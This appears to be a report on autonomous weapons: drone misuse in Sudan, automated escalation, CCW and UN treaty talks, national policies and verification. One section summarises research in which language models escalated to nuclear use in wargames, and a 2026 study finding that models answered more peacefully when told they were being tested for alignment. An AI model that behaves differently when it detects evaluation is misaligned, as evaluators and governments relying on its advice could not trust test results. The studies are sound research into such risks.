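The killing in Sudan is mainly evidence of misuse. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides had committed serious violations of the law of war with drones, some amounting to war crimes (allAfrica's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Sudan's RSF steps up deadly drone attacks on frontline cities* (2026) reports that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) seemed to reduce their attacks for several weeks under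 international pressure, then intensified them in September.

Autonomy could make this worse by removing the need for skilled pilots. A group with 500 drones and 20 trained crews can attack only as often as those crews can fly. If the drones found their own targets, the group could launch all 500 in one night, and no foreign government could ground them by persuading the operators to go home. Investigators could show that groups had begun using such drones if they recovered some that had no receiver for a pilot's commands and carried code listing what to attack, as they did in Ukraine after the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

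### Cheaper wars

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect leaders to start more wars once machines fight in place of their soldiers. Total civilian deaths could then rise even if each war kills fewer civilians. For example, if machines reduce civilian deaths in an average war by 40% but leaders start twice as many wars, total civilian deaths rise by 20%. Improving the weapons doesn't solve the problem, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers, which makes it even easier for leaders to start a war.

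Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a weak country can't deter an invader by killing its troops if the invader sends hardly any, so the weak country may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Journalists and civilian officials would also find it harder to learn what had happened in a battle with few human witnesses, so war crimes would be easier to hide. The researchers' main remedy is for armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, working alongside the machines.

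Under that remedy, a government would risk its soldiers' lives to make its leaders more reluctant to fight. Few governments would agree to it, least of all one defending itself.

Defenders of the technology can also reply that leaders consider more than their own casualties. Fujimoto and Benz explain that deterrence works by convincing a possible attacker that an attack will fail or bring unacceptable punishment. Cheap drones can help with both. A small country that can destroy an invader's tanks and shoot down its aircraft is harder to conquer, and one that can hit distant refineries can make an invasion expensive even if it loses ground. When both sides have drones, attacking may be no easier than before.

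This reply is persuasive for countries that can build or buy enough drones. It hardly applies to a poor country facing a rich one, or to civilians whose own government uses the drones against them. It also depends on whether the weapons help defenders more than attackers, which could change with each new model.

Sudan's war supports part of each argument. It started before the RSF used drones widely, so drones can't explain why it began, though they may help explain why it continues. Once both sides had comparable drones, large ground battles became less frequent, and each side could preserve its depleted forces while striking targets hundreds of kilometres away. Adel Abdel Latif, a retired Sudanese air force brigadier, told The National that neither side can win this way and that the war will go on unless they negotiate. Drones have made the fighting easier for both sides to sustain, while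 civilians suffer more of the harm.

Researchers could look for the effect by comparing how often governments launched cross-border strikes before and after they acquired uncrewed forces, and comparing any change with that in similar governments that had none. A rise only in operations that put no soldiers at risk would support Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Wars that never happened are much harder to count because deterrence, in a line that Fujimoto and Benz quote from a history of nuclear strategy, "succeeds when nothing happens".

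### Faster than leaders can react

Automated forces could also widen a war that neither government wanted. Suppose two rival countries each have drones and missile batteries that respond to attacks without waiting for approval. A drone on patrol misidentifies the other side's weather radar as an air-defence radar and destroys it. The other side's system detects the explosion, traces the drone to its launch site and fires on the site. The first side's system classifies this as the start of an offensive and attacks the missile batteries.

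Each country's engineers may have written a rule that looked reasonable on its own, such as returning fire at whoever fired first. If each response takes 20 seconds, the two sides could exchange 30 attacks in the ten minutes it takes an officer to read the first report and telephone a minister. By then both would have lost people and equipment, and neither government could be sure that the first attack was an accident.

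The risk of escalation depends largely on what the machines may do without human approval. A ship's gun can shoot down incoming missiles within seconds without widening the war, but a system that strikes back at the country that launched them widens it. Governments could automate interception and require a person to approve retaliation, but an army that expects to lose its launchers in the first minute would have a strong reason to automate both.

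A war between two armed forces that use AI is still hypothetical. Researchers have instead put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These experiments test the models' choices in a crisis, but not the speed of real weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. Each model ran three scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks.

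The models differed greatly in how often they chose nuclear attacks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not choose one in any scenario, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose one about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the work an illustrative proof of concept, and they did not run the same game with human players for comparison.

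Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that instructions can greatly affect how much a model escalates. They repeated the neutral scenario with one small model that had little safety training. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their result supports the view that the danger lies in how the models are used, but they did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. A government that thought restraint was making it lose the war could remove the instruction.

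In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed test with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

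| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time.

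All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, any nuclear step had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. At 10% per step, the chance of at least one accident in ten steps is 65%. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, which in one case was a final nuclear warning.

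The rules also help explain the results, since the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference. Restraint therefore usually meant losing territory. The models were also told that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. Because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The games show that these models would escalate when the rules rewarded it, but not how often they would do so in a real crisis, where a nuclear attack would have real consequences.

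The models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 12,800 answers covered 32 combinations of factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model showed a drop.

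A model's peaceful answer in an obvious test may not predict its advice in a real crisis, which makes it hard to certify the model as safe for military advice. Tests could also overstate the danger, because a model that treats Payne's crisis as a game may be more reckless than it would be if it believed the weapons were real.

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more immediate danger is that leaders will rely on the models' advice. A fairer test would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's recommendations, under rules that don't reward escalation, and compare how far they escalate. To learn whether automated weapons cause unintended escalation, investigators would need time-stamped records from real clashes. If machines had exchanged several rounds of fire before the first human decision, and neither government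 had intended the exchange, the feared escalation would have begun.

### Harms without a culprit

Textbooks differ on how to classify such harms. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class autonomous weapons as misuse, which they define as people intentionally using AI to cause harm. They use a separate category, systemic risk, for harm that no single actor intended, and they acknowledge that many real cases have several causes. The misuse label fits the drone strike on the mosque in El Fasher, but not a case in which two governments' defensive systems start shooting at each other.

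Automated escalation isn't an inherent danger in the strict sense either, because a country with no armed rival could own the same system without this risk. The risk from cheaper wars depends on political leaders as well as machines. Both risks are structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since one careful officer would hardly reduce them. The spread of parts is partly misuse, because some traders knowingly evade sanctions, but more than 300 companies are in the trade, so catching one changes little.

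Governments make the choices that produce these risks, but one government often can't remove them alone. If it keeps human approval for retaliation while its rival automates, it may reduce the chance of an accidental war but increase its own chance of losing a deliberate one. The clearest evidence of this pressure to automate would be an army that drops a safeguard its own officers consider useful and gives a rival's speed as the reason.

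## Rules on use and bans on systems

An army that fears a faster rival has little reason to keep a safeguard unless the rival keeps it too. This is why much of the argument over military AI has moved into treaty talks. People who blame how armies use the technology want governments to enforce existing law through training, weapons reviews and national policy. People who object to machines deciding whom to kill want to ban certain weapons, whoever owns them. Those who say "not yet" want weapons to pass tests before soldiers get them, and those who worry about arms races want limits that rivals accept together. So far, only the first group can rely on a body of international law already in force.

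### The two-tier proposal

Many governments that want a treaty support a compromise with two tiers. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people can't control and those that target people. The second would let armies keep the rest, but only within limits that preserve human control. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that more than 120 countries favour negotiating a treaty of this general kind.

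The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose stored target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's group of governmental experts, lists possible limits for the second tier. Commanders would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They would need a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning in flight, without human intervention.

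The ICRC would also limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it regains its protection when it returns to civilian use. A drone that recognises buses can't distinguish between these uses, a problem that rarely arises with tanks.

Someone who thinks the danger lies in misuse could accept most of the second tier. It is harder to decide whether the first tier should include anything that the law of war doesn't already forbid.

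### Three weapons under the proposal

A warship's defensive gun would remain legal. It fires at incoming missiles, which are military by nature, it covers only the area around the ship, and a sailor can switch it off. The limit on the number of attacks would need to be set carefully, because a gun that reached its limit too early would leave the crew defenceless against the remaining missiles. The crew would also have to keep the gun from firing at airliners. Restricting it to objects with a missile's speed and path would help.

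A drone with target lock falls outside both tiers if it can only follow a target its pilot marked. The pilot could mark a man on a bicycle, and the drone could chase him after the link failed, without breaching a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If the man was a civilian, the attack would still be a crime under existing law. The proposal would therefore not cover the piloted drones that Russian forces used against civilians in Kherson.

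The ICRC's proposal would change the law most in areas without civilians. Its wording would ban a drone that hunts people in an area, even if everyone there was an enemy soldier. Under existing law, an army could defend the same drone by arguing, as Schmitt does about the desert, that no civilians were present.

The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows why the ICRC wants both restrictions. Investigators found that the drone's software looked for objects such as propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people might not have covered it. But propane tanks at a petrol station aren't military by nature, so the limit on objects would have ruled out that target if the drone counted as autonomous.

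### What states removed in September

The expert group adopted its final text by consensus in September 2026, after three years of work. Earlier drafts had gone further, and the December draft included a paragraph under which states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, except for a minimum number kept for training and countermeasures. The group's chair dropped the paragraph during the last week, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

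More cuts followed when Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all international law.

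The result is closer to a set of rules on use than to a ban on systems. The cuts also removed the wording closest to Amodei's position, since a state wanting to require proof of reliability would have started from it. The narrower scope matters outside war. The ICRC had warned that police might acquire weapons that target people, and human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

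The text still defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. Some governments had reservations even about this. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant human control over a weapon.

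Surveillance platforms and decision-support systems are largely outside these talks.

### The November compromise

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that they start negotiating rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted only the states that had said they were ready to move to negotiations, and found 76. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

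The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's delegate had explained why at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia holds that humanitarian law already fully applies and sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also favours national guidelines, and NPR reports that in November it proposed five years of discussion on optional ones.

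Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its later objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a consensus.

Reports are less clear about other military powers. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states support a new protocol or are open to one. A government could prefer a non-binding agreement and still be willing to accept a binding one. Turkey's position is firmer. Its delegate said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

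Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president told reporters, so members compromised on a weaker verb (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). An expert group now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

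This commits states only to working on a text until 2028. They need not adopt it or make it binding, and they may go on developing, buying and using autonomous weapons in the meantime. Because the CCW works by consensus, any member can also block the result. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, this will probably favour a weak text that every member can accept. The mandate is still a step forward, since the previous one covered only "elements" of an instrument. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

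Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt a strong first tier without Russia's consent. But the United States, Russia and Israel have stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty and might well stay out of this one. A treaty without them would do little to reassure an army that fears one of them, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

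### Votes in New York

Votes in the UN General Assembly are a better guide to governments' opinions than the CCW's agreed texts, because no single country can block a General Assembly resolution.

| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against the 2024 resolution. The 2025 figures come from the UN General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does, approved another resolution. The ICRC counted 163 states supporting it.

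Support has barely changed since 2024, although the resolutions have asked for more. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution set up only informal consultations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed treaty negotiations. The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

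These resolutions aren't binding, and a government gives up little by voting for one. The 163 states that voted in favor in October far outnumber the roughly 100 that backed binding rules in Geneva a month later. Some of the difference arises because the Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties. Some governments may also be more willing to support the idea of a treaty than to be bound by one.

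### What American policy requires

In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. The weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or request instructions from an operator.

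The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban any class of them or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review some new weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A gun that defends a ship against missiles under sailors' supervision doesn't need the review, and neither does a drone with target lock, which the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. A drone that finds and attacks people on its own would need the review, and could go into service if the officials approved it.

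The word "appropriate" makes the policy flexible. An officer can exercise judgment by approving one strike, or by deciding to release a weapon over an area for two hours. People who think the danger lies in misuse consider this flexibility sensible, since a missile defence crew and a sniper need different rules. It also means that outsiders can rarely show that the Pentagon has broken the standard.

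In April 2026, without telling the public, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how the armed forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report, carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future. According to the chapter, a human in the loop currently "initiates actions", but the Pentagon expects to move to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon also makes the structural argument for removing its own human safeguard, writing that the speed of war and the progress of America's rivals may require "completely autonomous systems".

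The same doctrine warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. It also tells the military not to depend too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it has new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe present practice, but neither the directive nor the doctrine guarantees it for the future.

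A presidential memorandum in June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether officials met it. The lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that they didn't, given how quietly they approved the doctrine. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, so some members of Congress should learn of a revision even if the public doesn't.

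The wording of any update matters more than its date. If officials kept the review but dropped the realistic tests, they would remove the part of the policy that best addresses the concern about reliability. If they only clarified definitions, little would change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions and calls the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

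Congress could put limits into a statute, which a defence secretary couldn't rewrite alone. The proposed AI Guardrails Act is one attempt, and another is the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, which requires a second source on each target. A statute would also give Congress a clearer basis for demanding records. But it would bind only American forces, so it would not reassure anyone who fears that a rival will automate first.

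### Britain and China

Britain has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this lets the army decide how much involvement suits each case. At the September meeting, Britain's delegate wanted the talks to stay in the CCW and produce a mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

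China's position is less strict than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the others, which resembles the two-tier approach. But the paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, nobody can intervene at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

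Any agreement that restrained an arms race would have to include both China and the United States. According to Antena 3, American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. A private understanding between the two might do more to calm their rivalry than an optional text with a hundred signatures, but it would be harder for anyone else to check.

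### Controls on exports

Under export controls, a seller needs a licence because of what an item can do, and officials then consider who wants to buy it. These controls can take effect before anyone misuses a weapon, unlike training and criminal trials.

Export controls often measure the wrong capabilities for autonomous drones. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement from 1987, members apply their strictest controls to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Its founders were worried about nuclear warheads. Russia's small autonomous V2U drone falls far below that threshold, which doesn't depend on whether a pilot chooses the targets.

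Controls on parts can also fail, as they did when resellers sold Nvidia's small computers to Russia. The recognition model is even harder to control, since a supplier can send it over the internet.

Governments have a better chance of controlling complete weapons. Few companies make advanced loitering munitions, their customers are mostly armies, and shipments are harder to disguise. Armenia's delegate asked the CCW's experts to address the risk of buyers diverting autonomous weapons to others, and regretted that the revised text left this out. Such controls would still miss groups that build their own. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even create some autonomous weapons.

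### Could anyone detect a breach?

A drone with target lock and a drone that hunts may look identical to an inspector. Engineers could turn one into the other with a software update and reverse the change before an inspection. Under the September definition, a hunting mode counts even if the army never uses it, but an inspector would still have to find it in the code.

| Rule | What could reveal a breach | What could hide it |
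|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Code from a recovered drone | Encryption, or an explosion that destroys the computer |
| Only targets that are military by nature | What the drone hit | A claim that a pilot chose the target |
| Limits on area and time | Wreckage outside the area, or flight logs | The army keeps the logs and need not publish its limits |
| "Appropriate" human judgment | Internal reviews and reports to Congress | Secrecy, and the lack of a fixed standard |
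| Export controls | Customs data, or parts found in wreckage | Resale through small companies, or software sent online |

The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia show that investigators can sometimes learn a lot, but luck helped as much as method. An army that wanted to hide a breach could encrypt the code and fit a receiver that nobody used. The evidence also came to light only after the deaths, and it came from a country with an interest in publishing it.

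The rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would be the easiest of the battlefield rules to check, because anyone can see whether a drone has hit a tank or a petrol station. One wrong target might be an accident, but if drones without receivers kept hitting petrol stations and buses, the army would struggle to explain the pattern. A rule against targeting people would be harder to check. If such a drone killed a soldier in a trench, the strike would look the same whether the software was searching for people or for the machine gun beside him.

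Physical weapons are difficult to verify too. Chemical weapons have an international inspectorate, which confirmed the destruction of all 27 of Syria's chemical weapons production facilities. But in September 2024 its head said Syria's declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Inspectors of autonomous weapons would have no such factories to visit. They might not get the code either, since Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it doesn't require states to share source code or training data.

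Armies could allow some checks without giving away their software. Before each mission, a computer could record the drone's code, the mission's area and time limit, and the name of the officer who released the drone. The army would keep the record secret but give an outside body a short string of characters calculated from it. If anyone altered the record later, the string would no longer match. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask to see that mission's record and compare it with the wreckage.

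This arrangement would help an honest army prove its case, but it would not stop a dishonest one from leaving missions out of the system. A missing record would look suspicious only if investigators could show whose drone flew the mission. Governments would also have to agree to open a file after a strike that went badly wrong, and the Pentagon's delay in releasing its report on the Minab school suggests they might be reluctant.

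Opponents of a treaty can fairly argue that a ban nobody can verify restrains only the states that obey it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. But most states never built such weapons, and the law of war has the same weakness. Nobody inspects an officer's judgment about proportionality before a strike, yet governments still consider the proportionality rule worth having. The lack of verification matters much more to a country whose safety depends on its rival's compliance than to one deciding whether its own police or army may buy a weapon that hunts people.
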